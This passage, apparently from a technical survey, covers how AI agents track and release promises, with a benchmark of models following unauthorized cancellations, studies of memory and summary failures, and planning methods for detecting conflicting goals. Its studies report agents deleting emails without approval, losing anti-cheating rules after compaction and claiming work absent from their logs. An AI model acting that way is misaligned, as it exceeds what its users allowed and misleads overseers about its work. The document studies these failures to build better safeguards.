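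An agent that obeys the last speaker fails some of these versions, and so does one that obeys the highest-ranking speaker. The researchers crossed the fifteen versions with two gap lengths, eight kinds of task, three wordings, and the presence or absence of a written policy on who may cancel, which gave 15 × 2 × 8 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 episodes. They used the episodes from two kinds of task for tuning and report results on the other 1,080. They did not score the manager's own cancellations in episodes without a written policy, because it is debatable whether a manager may cancel a subordinate's request in that case.

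An agent can wrongly drop a promise or wrongly keep one. In an *unauthorized release*, it drops a promise without asking the creditor, relying on someone who has no standing to release it. In an *override*, it carries out a promise that someone with standing has released. An evaluation needs to measure both errors because an agent can avoid the first by never dropping a promise and the second by dropping every promise.

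### Smaller models lose the cancellation, larger ones obey anyone

Each cell in the next table gives the rate without the written policy, then with it.

| Model | Override | Unauthorized release | Promise dropped though nobody called it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% / 62% | 18% / 13% | 8% / 6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% / 43% | 19% / 5% | 8% / 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% / 25% | 61% / 56% | 64% / 67% |
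| GPT-6 Luna | 21% / 49% | 58% / 24% | 36% / 28% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% / 8% | 64% / 21% | 31% / 25% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% / 0% | 28% / 1% | 17% / 17% |

The last column matters because some apparent unauthorized releases are cases where the model forgot the commitment. Llama dropped commitments about as often when nobody had cancelled them, so its 61% is weak evidence of whose cancellations it accepts.

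Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma mostly lost track of the cancellation. In a typical run, the agent replies "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday" and then books the room a few messages later. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol remembered cancellations but accepted them from almost anyone who gave them directly. Without the policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an ordinary colleague called it off directly and in 97% when the manager did, while GPT-6.1 Sol dropped it in 83% and 100%. GPT-6.1 Sol was more careful when a colleague reported a cancellation second-hand, checking with the creditor in 89% of runs, but it never checked when the manager reported one.

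Wei and colleagues attribute the contrast to scale. The comparison within the Qwen family supports this, since override after the creditor's own direct cancellation fell from 69% in the 9B model to 0% in the 27B model. But the two models also differ in model release and numerical precision. Turning on reasoning in the smaller models had a similar effect without changing either the model release or the precision. With reasoning on, Gemma's override rate without the policy fell from 53% to 9%, while its unauthorized releases rose.

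Most models also let someone other than the creditor reinstate a cancelled promise. In runs without the policy, when a colleague said to go ahead after the creditor had cancelled, five of the six models followed the colleague's instruction 67% to 100% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol did so 8% of the time.

### Knowing the rule and knowing the state

The written policy eliminated most of the larger models' unauthorized releases but few of the smaller models' overrides. To find out why, the researchers replaced the policy with other information. They told the models in one sentence that only the person promised, or someone that person names, can release a promise. They also tried showing the models, at every step, a record of whom the promise was owed to, and then the same record with a line on whether anyone with standing had released it. The researchers filled in these records correctly themselves,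 so the results show what accurate information can do, not what an agent would achieve alone.

| Information supplied | Unauthorized release, Qwen3.8-27B | Unauthorized release, GPT-6 Luna | Override, Qwen3.5-9B | Override, Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 58% | 67% | 53% |
| The rule | 37% | 55% | 72% | 46% |
| Whom the promise is owed to | 10% | 19% | 63% | 74% |
| Whom it is owed to, and its status | 10% | 10% | 24% | 32% |

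When the agent knew the creditor, it made far fewer unauthorized releases, but Gemma's override rate rose. The record still listed an open commitment to Alice after she had called it off, and the agent acted on the record. Only the status line reduced overrides, but not for Llama, whose override rate was 47% without the line and 58% with it.

If a list of promises and creditors has no status field, a conflict detector using it will report false conflicts with promises that have ended, and an agent that reads the list may start carrying out those promises.

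### A ledger the agent keeps itself

Outside an experiment, nobody fills in the record correctly for the agent. Wei and colleagues therefore gave five of the models (all but GPT-6.1 Sol, which never overrode) two tools to keep a commitment ledger. One adds a promise and its creditor, and the other changes a promise's status to open, released, done or on hold and records who caused the change. The agent saw its ledger after every message.

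Without the policy, the ledger reduced overrides from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 53% to 4% for Gemma and from 21% to 0% for GPT-6 Luna. Llama recorded 97% of the valid releases but still overrode in 24% of runs, so a correct entry does not guarantee correct action. *When Does Memory Help? (2026)* found the same gap in a different test, where the agent acted on the correct latest value in only 30 of the 55 episodes in which its memory system had retrieved it.

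Without a rule about who may release a promise, the ledger also led models to treat promises as released when they were still owed. In 42% to 85% of runs, the models recorded releases based on messages from people who had no authority to release them. After subtracting each model's ordinary forgetting, unauthorized releases rose from 11% to 55% for Gemma and from 9% to 67% for Qwen3.5-9B. A detector that trusted these ledgers would miss real conflicts because it would count tents as free when customers still expected them.

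Adding the written policy to the ledger fixed much of this. GPT-6 Luna then recorded no false releases and handled 83% of episodes fully correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. False releases remained common in Llama's ledger (68%) and Qwen3.5-9B's (46%).

The experiment made record-keeping easier than it would be in practice. Each episode contained one promise that mattered, and the researchers wrote the first entry for it. The experiment did not measure how often an agent forgets to record a promise, or how well it distinguishes among forty entries.

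### Missing and outdated entries

Some agent systems already keep a list of tasks. The ledger in *MechMath Agent Team (2026)*, a system for mathematical research, records each task with its ID, owner and status, and a program checks that every pending item has an owner. That is enough to coordinate work, but the ledger doesn't record the creditor (the party the task is owed to), so it doesn't show who has the authority to cancel a task.

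*Always-On Agents (2026)*, a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes two typical failures of task ledgers. The agent may treat a finished or cancelled task as still open, or it may resume an obligation even though the circumstances it depended on have changed. Both occur when nobody updates the ledger entry after the task or its circumstances change.

Memory systems often fail to make such updates when the change is stated in ordinary prose. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five systems by telling them that one company rule had replaced another. Three recorded the change in none of the nine scenarios, and the other two recorded it in four and six. In a separate test, the researchers marked the old rule as revoked themselves. In two set-ups, one with its default filter switched off, a search still returned the old rule and ranked it above the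 new one, and agents took the action the old rule permitted in 43.1% of trials. Telling the agents to ignore superseded rules lowered this only to 37.2%, because the text they received did not say which rule was superseded. Filtering out revoked records before the agents saw them lowered it to zero.

Unannounced changes are harder still to track. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google has since replaced, gave answers that fitted the new situation 55.2% of the time. LightMem, the best of five existing memory systems, retrieved the outdated entry for comparison in 60.5% of cases but judged that only 3.3% of those entries needed updating. A prototype that checks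 whether each old entry still holds when new information arrives raised its underlying model's accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%.

A promise calls for more caution than a stored fact. Cleo does not release the shop from its promise by mentioning a broken leg, so the agent should ask her before it gives the tent away. Until she answers, the agent can mark the promise as on hold in the ledger, but the detector should still count the tent as promised.

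### Summaries that drop a condition

An agent that works for days produces more text than its model can read at once. The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarizes the work so far and continues from the summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to suggest emails for deletion but not act until the user told it to. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. In a broader test, summaries kept only 17% of such standing instructions on average. Extracting the instructions separately and attaching them to the summary preserved more than 90%, which is a good reason to keep commitments outside the summary too.

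The loss can be hard to notice. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, followed agents that had to rebuild two programs from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. For the two models with the longest context windows, scores barely changed with how early compaction happened, because the agents could recover their progress by rereading their files. They could not recover the rules this way, because no file contained them. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as instructions about what to build.

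Promises resemble the instructions that summaries tend to lose, because they limit how the agent may do its work and often appear in a single message. Losing even part of a promise can change the result of a conflict check. If a summary keeps "a tent for Cleo" but drops "if the deposit arrives by Friday", the detector treats a conditional offer as a firm booking and raises a false alarm. Repeated rewriting makes such losses more likely. *Decision-Sufficient State Representations (2026)* measured how much a game-playing model lost by relying on a short written state instead of the full history. The loss grew with the number of rewrites, mostly over the first ten.

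### Records that contradict each other

When several sessions write to one store, it may end up with two entries for the same promise, one open and one released. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured what happens when a store keeps every version of a fact that has changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. An ordinary similarity search returned an outdated version first for 53% of questions. Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the outdated one stayed in the results. Outdated versions reduced accuracy even when they appeared further down. In a comparison of two stores that returned the same statement first for every question, one also returned old versions below it. With no dates shown, the two models that read the results were 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points less accurate with that store.

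Overwriting the old version avoids the clutter, but only if the program recognizes that both entries concern the same thing. A method that compared the wording of entries found the current version for 85.9% of questions when every entry used full names, but for only 51.3% when later entries used short forms such as a surname. A commitment ledger can avoid much of this problem by giving each promise a number and requiring later updates to cite it. The detector can then select every open entry for a given item and date without a similarity search.

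Contradictions also arise when an agent keeps revising its own record. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) studies records of permissions, which people grant, narrow and revoke much as they make and release promises. One model maintained the record from an organization's messages, and a second model acted on the record alone. The second model carried out 0.8% of the requests it should have refused when the first wrote a structured record from the full history at once, and 27.7% when the first updated the record after each batch of messages. Some errors occurred because the first model mistook a colleague's remark for a change of permission, and others because an update failed to save and the old permission stayed in place. Rebuilding the record from the full history every three batches reduced the rate to 4.3%, although errors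 returned if misleading messages arrived after the last rebuild.

The second model rarely caught these mistakes. When the record wrongly permitted an action, the model took it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the record, it took the action in only 1 of 390. A conflict detector that relies on a ledger would be just as vulnerable to errors in that ledger.

### Working out status from the original events

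Keeping the original messages makes it possible to correct a wrong entry. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores every event word for word in a log that the agent can add to but not edit. When old material leaves the model's context window, a short index entry remains with the exact address of the original. The system scored 73.1% on questions about histories of ten million tokens, 5.1 points above the best published result, though the competing systems used different models.

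A commitment ledger could work in the same way, with each change of status pointing to the message that caused it. For Cleo's tent, the history might look like this:

| Date | Event | Status of Cleo's promise | Tents needed, 16–18 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | The agent promises Cleo a tent | Active | 2, with Ana's |
| 7 October | The agent books a tent for Ben | Active | 3 |
| 8 October | Cleo's brother writes that she no longer needs it | Active; the agent asks Cleo | 3 |
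| 9 October | Cleo confirms | Released | 2 |

An agent that took the brother's word would have marked the conflict resolved a day early and been right only by luck.

Computing each commitment's status in ordinary code prevents mistakes in updating the status, but not mistakes in reading the messages. Cerruti and colleagues tried this approach for permissions, using a model to extract the changes from each batch of messages and a program to apply them in order. Wrongly permitted actions fell from 23.4% to 9.3%, but the share of legitimate requests that went through also fell, from 93.0% to 68.6%. The main cause was that the model overlooked changes, which blocked legitimate work when it missed a grant and left an old permission in force when it missed a revocation.

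## Finding steps that undo each other: methods from automated planning

Even an error-free ledger lists an agent's commitments without showing whether the agent can keep them all. Automated planning, the field that develops programs for computing sequences of actions, offers ways to check. Its methods suit cases like the deleted spreadsheet, where a step taken for one purpose destroys something the agent needs to keep an earlier promise. They all start from a written description of what each action requires and changes.

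### States, preconditions and effects

A planner represents the state of the world as a set of facts and treats any fact outside the set as false. An action a has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can perform it. It also has effects: the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). Performing a in state S produces the state

S′ = (S ∪ add(a)) \ del(a).

A planning problem consists of an initial state, the available actions and a set of goals. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state in which all the goals hold. If the goals are the agent's open commitments and no plan exists, the commitments are incompatible, provided the actions are described correctly.

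A planner's goals must all be true at the end of the plan, but some commitments only need to be met at some point along the way. The shop can lend its only tent to Ana and then to Ben during the month, even though they cannot both have it at the end. To encode Ana's loan as a goal, the lending action can have an extra effect, "Ana has had a tent", that no later action makes false. A promise to keep something true throughout a period must be encoded differently.

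### Causal links and threats

Partial-order planners add steps to a plan and fix the order of two steps only when they have to. McAllester and Rosenblatt (1991), in *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, gave a simple algorithm of this kind that never examines the same partial plan twice. It builds on NONLIN, a planner from the 1970s by Austin Tate, who introduced the causal link. This is a record of the form

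producer —condition→ consumer,

which means that the producer step makes the condition true and the consumer step needs it. Another step threatens the link if it makes the condition false and the ordering so far allows it to fall between the producer and the consumer. The planner can remove the threat by moving the step before the producer, which planners call demotion, or after the consumer, which they call promotion.

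Suppose that on Monday an agent uploads a report to a shared folder so that a client can open it until 5 p.m. on Friday. On Wednesday the agent adopts the subgoal of archiving the folder. The two actions have these descriptions:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | The folder is in use | The client can open the report | Nothing |
| Archive the folder | The folder is in use | The folder is archived | The client can open the report; the folder is in use |

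The promise covers the whole period, so the checker adds an artificial step called "access ends", fixes it at 5 p.m. on Friday, and gives it the precondition that the client can open the report. The causal link is then

upload —the client can open the report→ access ends.

Archiving makes this condition false, and nothing in the plan yet stops it from happening before Friday evening, so it threatens the link. Access has to end after the upload, which leaves three possible orders.

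| Order | Does the client have access until Friday? | Can the agent still choose this order on Wednesday? |
|---|---|---|
| Archive, upload, access ends | Only if the agent creates a new folder for the upload | No, because it uploaded the report on Monday |
| Upload, archive, access ends | No | Yes |
| Upload, access ends, archive | Yes | Yes, unless the archiving has an earlier deadline |

Demotion is no longer possible once the producer has run, so a program that checks a live agent can often repair the ordering only by delaying the threatening step. If the agent has also promised its IT department to archive the folder by Thursday evening, delaying that step doesn't work either.

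Penberthy and Weld's *UCPOP* adds a third repair for actions whose effects depend on circumstances. In its example, a briefcase at home contains a paycheck, and the goals are to have the paycheck at home and a dictionary at the office. Carrying the briefcase to the office moves everything inside it, which threatens the condition that the paycheck is at home. The planner therefore adds the subgoal that the paycheck is not in the briefcase, and takes it out first. Likewise, the agent could move the report to another folder on Thursday and then archive the old folder. This works if the client's web link follows the file. If the link contains the folder's name, moving the report breaks it, so the repair threatens the same condition as the archiving did. The agent would then need to put a copy elsewhere and send the client a new link before archiving the folder.

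If none of the three repairs removes a threat, the planner rejects only the partial plan that contains it. It then backtracks and looks for another way to make the condition true, such as emailing the client the report if the promise allows that. The commitments are incompatible only if every alternative fails. A threat is a sign of a possible conflict in the sense used earlier, and a complete search is needed to be certain that the commitments are incompatible.

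Checking a finished run is easier because the order of the steps is already fixed. The program searches the log for any step between a producer and its consumer that made the condition false. If it finds one, and no later step restored the condition before the consumer ran, the agent broke the promise. If a promise covers a whole period, making the condition false even temporarily breaks it.

### When taking goals one at a time fails

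An agent can fail to meet two compatible goals because it finishes one before starting the other. The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman described in his doctoral research in the 1970s. Block C is on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goals are to have A on B and B on C. The agent can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

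Suppose the agent first tries to get A onto B. It moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to move B onto C. If it first tries to get B onto C, it puts B on C while C is still on A, and then has to take both off to reach A. The working plan alternates between the goals: move C to the table, put B on C, then put A on B.

Causal links explain this order. B must be clear on top when the agent puts it on C, and putting A on B would cover it, so A has to move after B. C must also be clear on top when the agent moves it to the table, and putting B on C would cover it, so B has to move after C. UCPOP, Penberthy and Weld's planner, found a solution after considering 12 partial plans.

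Repeated undoing in an agent's log is poor evidence that its commitments conflict, because the agent may have been working in the wrong order. In that case, a better plan would let it keep every commitment. A planner can distinguish the two cases by searching for an order that works.

### How Graphplan shows that no plan exists

Blum and Furst (1997), in *Fast Planning Through Planning Graph Analysis*, point out that most partial-order planners of the time were not guaranteed to stop when a problem had no solution. A conflict detector needs that guarantee, because a search that never ends cannot confirm a conflict. Blum and Furst's planner, Graphplan, is guaranteed to stop on such problems and can often recognize an impossible set of goals with little computation.

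Graphplan builds a graph whose levels alternate between facts that might be true at a given step and actions that the agent might then take. For every fact there is also a "do nothing" action that carries it forward to the next level. The planner marks pairs that cannot occur together, using three rules:

- Two actions exclude each other if one makes false a precondition of the other or a fact that the other makes true.
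- Two actions also exclude each other if one has a precondition that excludes a precondition of the other at the level before.
- Two facts exclude each other if every action that could produce one excludes every action that could produce the other.

Blum and Furst illustrate the rules with an example about a rocket. The rocket and one passenger, Alex, start in London, and another passenger, Jason, starts in Paris.

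| Level | Pair | Exclusive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, step 1 | Fly to Paris; load Alex in London | Yes | Flying removes the rocket from London, where loading needs it |
| Facts, step 2 | Rocket in London; rocket in Paris | Yes | The rocket would have to stay and fly at once |
| Facts, step 2 | Alex aboard; rocket in Paris | Yes | Loading and flying exclude each other at step 1 |
| Actions, step 2 | Load Alex in London; load Jason in Paris | Yes | They need the rocket in different cities |
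| Facts, step 3 | Alex aboard; rocket in Paris | No | Alex can board at step 1 and the rocket can fly at step 2 |

The rule that a rocket cannot be in two cities at once follows from the description of flying and the fact that the rocket starts in one place, so nobody had to write it by hand. A conflict checker could similarly derive that one van cannot make two deliveries at once from the van's location and a description of driving.

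The change between steps 2 and 3 shows how a deadline can create a conflict. No plan can get Alex aboard and the rocket to Paris in one round of actions, but two rounds are enough. Graphplan measures time only in rounds, so it doesn't represent how many hours a flight takes.

As the graph grows, facts never disappear from later levels, and pairs that stop excluding each other stay compatible. Eventually two neighbouring levels are identical, and every later level is the same. If a goal is missing there, or two goals exclude each other, no plan of any length exists. On an unsolvable puzzle about a monkey and some bananas, Graphplan reached this result at step 7 without searching for a plan, in 2.8 seconds on a workstation of the time. The graph's size and the time needed to build it grow polynomially with the number of objects, starting facts, action types and steps, as long as each action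 type involves a fixed number of objects.

The exclusions compare only pairs, so they can miss conflicts among three or more goals. Blum and Furst give the example of three blocks with the goals A on B, B on C, and C on A. The agent can achieve any two of these together, so no pair is excluded, but all three would form a loop. As with the two tents and three customers, the conflict appears only when all three are considered together. In such cases Graphplan has to search. It stores each set of goals that it has proved unreachable at a given level. After the graph stops changing, Graphplan reports that no plan exists if another round of search adds no unreachable sets at the level where the changes stopped.

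The rules can miss conflicts between pairs too. Blum and Furst show that finding every exclusive pair can be as hard as planning. If we split the goals of any planning problem into two halves and create one new goal to stand for each half, deciding whether the two new goals exclude each other is the same as deciding whether the original problem has a solution. So although an exclusion at the final level proves that two goals conflict, the absence of one does not prove that they are compatible.

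### Finding which goals conflict

An agent that cannot keep all forty of its commitments needs to know which ones conflict. Researchers in oversubscription planning study problems in which an agent has more goals than it can meet. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) calls a minimal conflict set a "minimal unsolvable goal subset" and uses a planner to determine what is achievable.

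In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) pair minimal conflict sets with minimal correction sets. A minimal correction set is a group of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, with no goal removed unnecessarily. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match both fill the evening, so they form the only minimal conflict set. Dropping either one resolves the conflict, so there are two minimal correction sets, each containing one of these goals.

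When several conflicts overlap, the correction sets show which commitments are most useful to renegotiate. Suppose an agent has four commitments:

- K: keep the client's access to the report until Friday
- A: archive the folder by Thursday
- B: finish a backup by Thursday
- M: move a database by Thursday

Archiving on time (A) would end the client's access (K), and the agent has time for only two of the three jobs due on Thursday (A, B and M). The minimal conflict sets are therefore {K, A} and {A, B, M}. A correction set must contain at least one member of each, so the minimal correction sets are {A}, {K, B} and {K, M}. Postponing the archiving resolves both conflicts. Someone who considered only the first conflict might have withdrawn the client's access instead, which would still have left too many jobs for Thursday.

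A simple way to find one minimal conflict set is to start with the full list of goals, remove each in turn, and use a planner to check whether the remaining goals can all be achieved. The removed goal goes back in only if they can. Here, removing K leaves {A, B, M}, which is still impossible, so K stays out. Removing A, B or M then makes the rest achievable, so each goes back in, and the result is {A, B, M}. This takes one planner call per goal but finds only one of the conflict sets, and trying the goals in another order might find {K, A} instead.

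Finding all the minimal conflict sets takes much more computation. An agent with time for only ten of twenty equally long tasks has 167,960 of them, one for every group of eleven tasks. *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) tested such analyses on problems adapted from planning competitions. It found that computing all the dependencies among the goals was reasonably feasible, and that computing only those that follow from one goal a user asks about was much more effective. A follow-up, *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler et al., 2020), made the computation much faster by using symbolic search, which processes many states together, and by skipping parts of the search. It also extended the method to goals about the course of a plan, such as keeping a file available until a certain event.

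An agent that takes on commitments gradually can skip much of this work. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* describes reporting only the conflict sets that contain a newly added goal. If the earlier commitments were compatible and nothing else has changed, any new conflict must include the new commitment. The checker can therefore run just before the agent accepts a task and examine only the sets that contain that task. It must also run after a setback, such as a torn tent.

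Each of these checks depends on a planner. Blum and Furst note that even planning with simple preconditions and effects is at least PSPACE-hard, which means no known method avoids exponential running times on all problems. With n facts there can be 2ⁿ states, or about a billion for 30 facts, and the planner may have to rule out a large share of them to prove that no plan exists. A working detector therefore needs a time limit and should report "unknown" when it reaches the limit. Treating a timeout as proof that the commitments are compatible would make the detector least reliable on the most complicated schedules.

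### Detecting an abandoned commitment from behaviour

An agent that cannot keep both of two commitments may drop one without saying so. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes a way for the party owed a commitment to detect this from the actions of the agent that made it. The method needs a planning description of the environment, the promised outcome, and a complete record of the actions so far. It does not rely on the agent's reports, which matters because agents often claim to have done work that does not appear in their logs.

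After each action, the program estimates how many steps remain to the promised outcome. It also computes landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the outcome. For a parcel that has to go by air, being at the departure airport is a landmark. The program uses the nearest landmarks to predict which actions would be useful next. It labels an action suboptimal if the action was not among those predicted and the estimated number of remaining steps has increased. Requiring both conditions makes the labels considerably more accurate, because a program using landmarks alone was wrong about most of the actions it labelled.

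The program reports abandonment when the share of suboptimal actions exceeds a threshold the creditor chooses. It also checks for irreversible changes, such as the loss of a fact that the outcome depends on and no action can restore. In one example, a plane is committed to delivering two boxes and makes two unnecessary flights among its nine actions. A threshold of 30% allows up to 2.7 suboptimal actions, so the program treats the plane as still committed. In another, a truck takes two wrong turns before heading for its destination. The threshold is zero, so the program reports abandonment even though the truck is on its way.

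Pereira and colleagues tested the method in eight simulated domains, mostly transport and delivery problems with about 10 to 24 actions per run.

| Domains | Abandonment reports that were correct | Abandoned commitments detected |
|---|---|---|
| Six of the eight | 100% | 80–100% |
| Satellite, where satellites collect and transmit data | 80–100% | 60–80% |
| Sokoban, where an agent pushes boxes through a grid | 83–100% | 60–100% |

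The ranges cover three thresholds, listed as 0%, 5% and 10% in the results but as 0%, 10% and 30% in the description of the test problems. With ten problems per threshold, one or two cases can change a percentage a lot. For each domain, the researchers used the distance estimates that had worked best in their earlier tests, which probably makes the figures somewhat optimistic. The program did worse in Satellite because the estimates often failed to increase when the agent went off course.

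The rule for suboptimal actions has a larger weakness for detecting broken promises. An action unrelated to the promised outcome leaves the estimated distance unchanged, so the program does not count it as suboptimal. Because the threshold is a share of all actions, each unrelated action also increases the number of suboptimal actions allowed before the agent is flagged. An agent that promises a report and then spends the week on other work would pass unless it did something that made the report harder to finish. The method detects movement away from a goal, so a deadline check would have to catch cases where a language-model agent simply forgets the goal.

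### What carries over to language-model agents

Planning programs can prove that a set of goals is impossible, but only in the world as described to them. Penberthy and Weld's planner assumes that the initial state is completely known, the set of objects never changes, each action has a predictable result, and nothing changes except through the planned actions. None of these assumptions holds reliably for a language-model agent in a company, where colleagues move files, customers cancel, and tool calls fail.

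The more basic obstacle is that most tools have no written preconditions and effects. A tool's description usually gives its name, the arguments it accepts and a sentence or two about its purpose. The description of a tool that archives folders may omit that archiving breaks shared links to the files. Some tools have no fixed effects to write down. A coding agent with command-line access can delete one temporary file or an entire project with the same tool, and the effects of a command that deletes everything in a folder depend on what the folder contains when the command runs.

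If the description leaves out something the agent could do, such as emailing the report, the planner may find no plan and report a conflict that isn't there. If it leaves out a harmful effect, such as the broken link, the planner will accept a plan that breaks a promise.

A program could infer the missing descriptions from logs. It would compare the facts before and after each successful call and record the changes as effects. Facts that were true before every successful call would be candidate preconditions. With few examples, this method yields false preconditions. If the agent has archived folders only on Mondays, the program may conclude that archiving requires a Monday, and a planner that relied on this would report false conflicts. Harmful effects are harder to learn because they often don't appear in any log. When archiving a folder breaks a link, the tool still returns "done", and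 only the client finds out. An inferred model's accuracy on ordinary effects is therefore weak evidence that it would reveal threats.

Language models can do part of the translation. Fouilhé and colleagues use them to turn a user's wishes into formal goals, which a planner then uses in its computations. A request never to bring the kids shopping becomes □¬at(kid, store), meaning the child is never at the store. When the user asks how to find time to cook dinner, the planner computes that the match must be dropped, and a language model puts this into a sentence. The same method could turn an agent's promises into goals. A mistranslated promise could make the planner's answer wrong, so a user should be able to see the formal goals in plain words before anyone cancels a commitment because of them.

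Causal links are useful even without a full planner. For each open commitment, the ledger can store the condition it depends on, the step that made the condition true and how long it must hold. Before the agent deletes, moves, overwrites or revokes anything, a program compares the action with the stored conditions. This requires describing the effects of only the few tools that can destroy something. If those effects are uncertain, the program can test the condition directly, for example by trying the client's link in a copy of the folder before the agent archives the real one. This check would have stopped the agent from deleting the spreadsheet on Thursday, but it wouldn't find a shortage of tents or hours, because no single step in those cases destroys anything.

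## Finding interference between goals pursued at the same time

A planner builds a course of action from single steps, which can take too long when the world changes while it computes. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents avoid most of this work by using plans that a programmer wrote in advance. Each agent stores its beliefs about the world, its goals, and a library of plans for reaching those goals. When it adopts a goal, it picks a suitable plan and commits to it, a commitment called an intention. A plan may contain subgoals, and the agent picks plans for these when it reaches them.

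BDI agents usually pursue several goals at once, running a step for one goal and then a step for another. Each plan may work alone, but a step in one can ruin a later step in another. *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* (Winikoff, 2011) reports that Jason, JACK, 2APL and many other platforms for building such agents did not check for such interference.

### Screening new options against existing plans

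Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, argue that an agent's plans should be consistent with each other and with its beliefs. Roughly, the agent should be able to carry out all its plans together if its beliefs are true. This is weaker than requiring that its commitments actually be compatible. An agent that wrongly believes it owns three tents can have consistent plans to supply all three and still let a customer down.

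Consistency also saves the agent effort. Once it plans to attend a meeting, it need not consider anything that would keep it away. In Bratman and colleagues' design, a *compatibility filter* compares each new option with the existing plans and discards the ones that conflict, so the agent weighs only the rest. To save effort, the filter must take much less computation than the weighing. It could, for instance, check only for overlaps in time and place. Such simple filters make mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through some incompatible options, such as a second booking for a rental tent that is already reserved, and a "clogged" one blocks some compatible options, such as a booking for a tent that is free.

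The conflicts the filter can find depend on how much the agent has already decided. Someone who plans to spend all their cash at lunch can still plan to buy a book, because they can pay by card. The conflict appears only when they decide to pay for the book in cash. A detector therefore has to run again whenever the agent fills in a detail, even if the agent has made no new promise.

Sometimes an agent should reconsider a plan because something better has come up. Bratman and colleagues add a *filter override*, a list of circumstances in which the agent weighs an incompatible option against the existing plan. In their example, a repair robot arrives with a new picture tube for a broken display and finds that the contrast is turned down. Reconsidering is worthwhile here because adjusting the contrast is far cheaper than replacing the tube. If the robot instead finds that the old tube is repairable,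 comparing repair with replacement may take more time than the better choice saves. No setting of the override handles every such case correctly. This trade-off makes sense for an agent's own subgoals, but a better offer does not release an agent from a promise, so the override should at most lead the agent to ask the creditor for a release.

Options that pass the filter may still differ in what they cost, given everything else the agent plans to do. Pollack and Horty (1999), in *There's More to Life Than Making Plans*, list assessing alternatives among the tasks of managing plans, alongside managing commitments and monitoring the environment. One way to price an option in context is to count only what it adds:

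cost(option | plans) = cost(plans and option together) − cost(plans).

Suppose a shop's van is already going to the station on Friday. A delivery to the hotel next door would take 45 minutes as a separate trip but adds only five minutes to this one. If the van had to be across town at that hour, the same delivery might require a taxi, and the added cost would be the fare. If the agent has no way to do both, the added cost is infinite and the option is incompatible with the plans. The calculation also measures borderline cases, such as two promises that the agent can keep only by buying a second tent.

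### Summarizing what each goal will or might do

A program can compare two goals only if it has a record of what each is meant to achieve. Many BDI platforms treated a goal only as a trigger for a procedure. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, point out that an agent built this way can't determine whether it has reached a goal, whether the goal has become impossible, or whether the goal interferes with another. They write a goal as Goal(s, P, f), meaning that the agent should bring about s using the plans in P and give up if f becomes true.

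To find interference, Thangarajah and colleagues arrange goals and plans in a tree. The top-level goal is at the root, below it are the plans that could achieve it, below each plan are its subgoals, and so on. The agent must complete every subgoal in a plan but needs only one plan for each goal. The method then works as follows:

1. Starting at the bottom of the tree, a program summarizes the effects of each goal and plan. A plan's definite effects include the definite effects of all its subgoals. An effect is definite for a goal only if every plan for that goal has it. If only some of the plans have it, the effect is potential.
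2. While the agent works, it keeps a list of protected conditions. Some have to hold for as long as a plan is running. Others are results that one step has produced for a later step, much like the causal links in a planner.
3. Before taking on a goal or running a step, the agent compares its effects with the protected conditions. The goal may be safe, certain to interfere, or able to interfere depending on which plans the agent picks.
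4. The agent postpones anything that would interfere until the condition no longer needs protection. It updates the summaries as it goes, because each choice of plan rules out some potential effects and makes others definite.

Suppose an agent has promised to send a client a report on Friday. On Wednesday it saves a file of figures for the report in its workspace, so it protects the condition that this file exists. It also has the goal of freeing 50 GB of disk space by Thursday evening, and its library contains two plans for this.

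| Part of the tree | Definite effects | Potential effects |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1: empty the workspace | 50 GB is free; the figures are gone | None |
| Plan 2: move old recordings to cloud storage | 50 GB is free | None |
| Goal: free 50 GB by Thursday | 50 GB is free | The figures are gone |

For the goal as a whole, losing the figures is only a potential effect, so the check returns a possible conflict. Choosing to empty the workspace makes the conflict certain, because the agent would miss Thursday's deadline if it waited until after Friday's report. Moving the recordings avoids the conflict. If the cloud storage is full, emptying the workspace is the only plan left, and losing the figures becomes a definite effect of the goal. The agent then cannot meet both goals with the plans it has. A person would copy the figures somewhere else before emptying the workspace, but the library contains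 no such plan.

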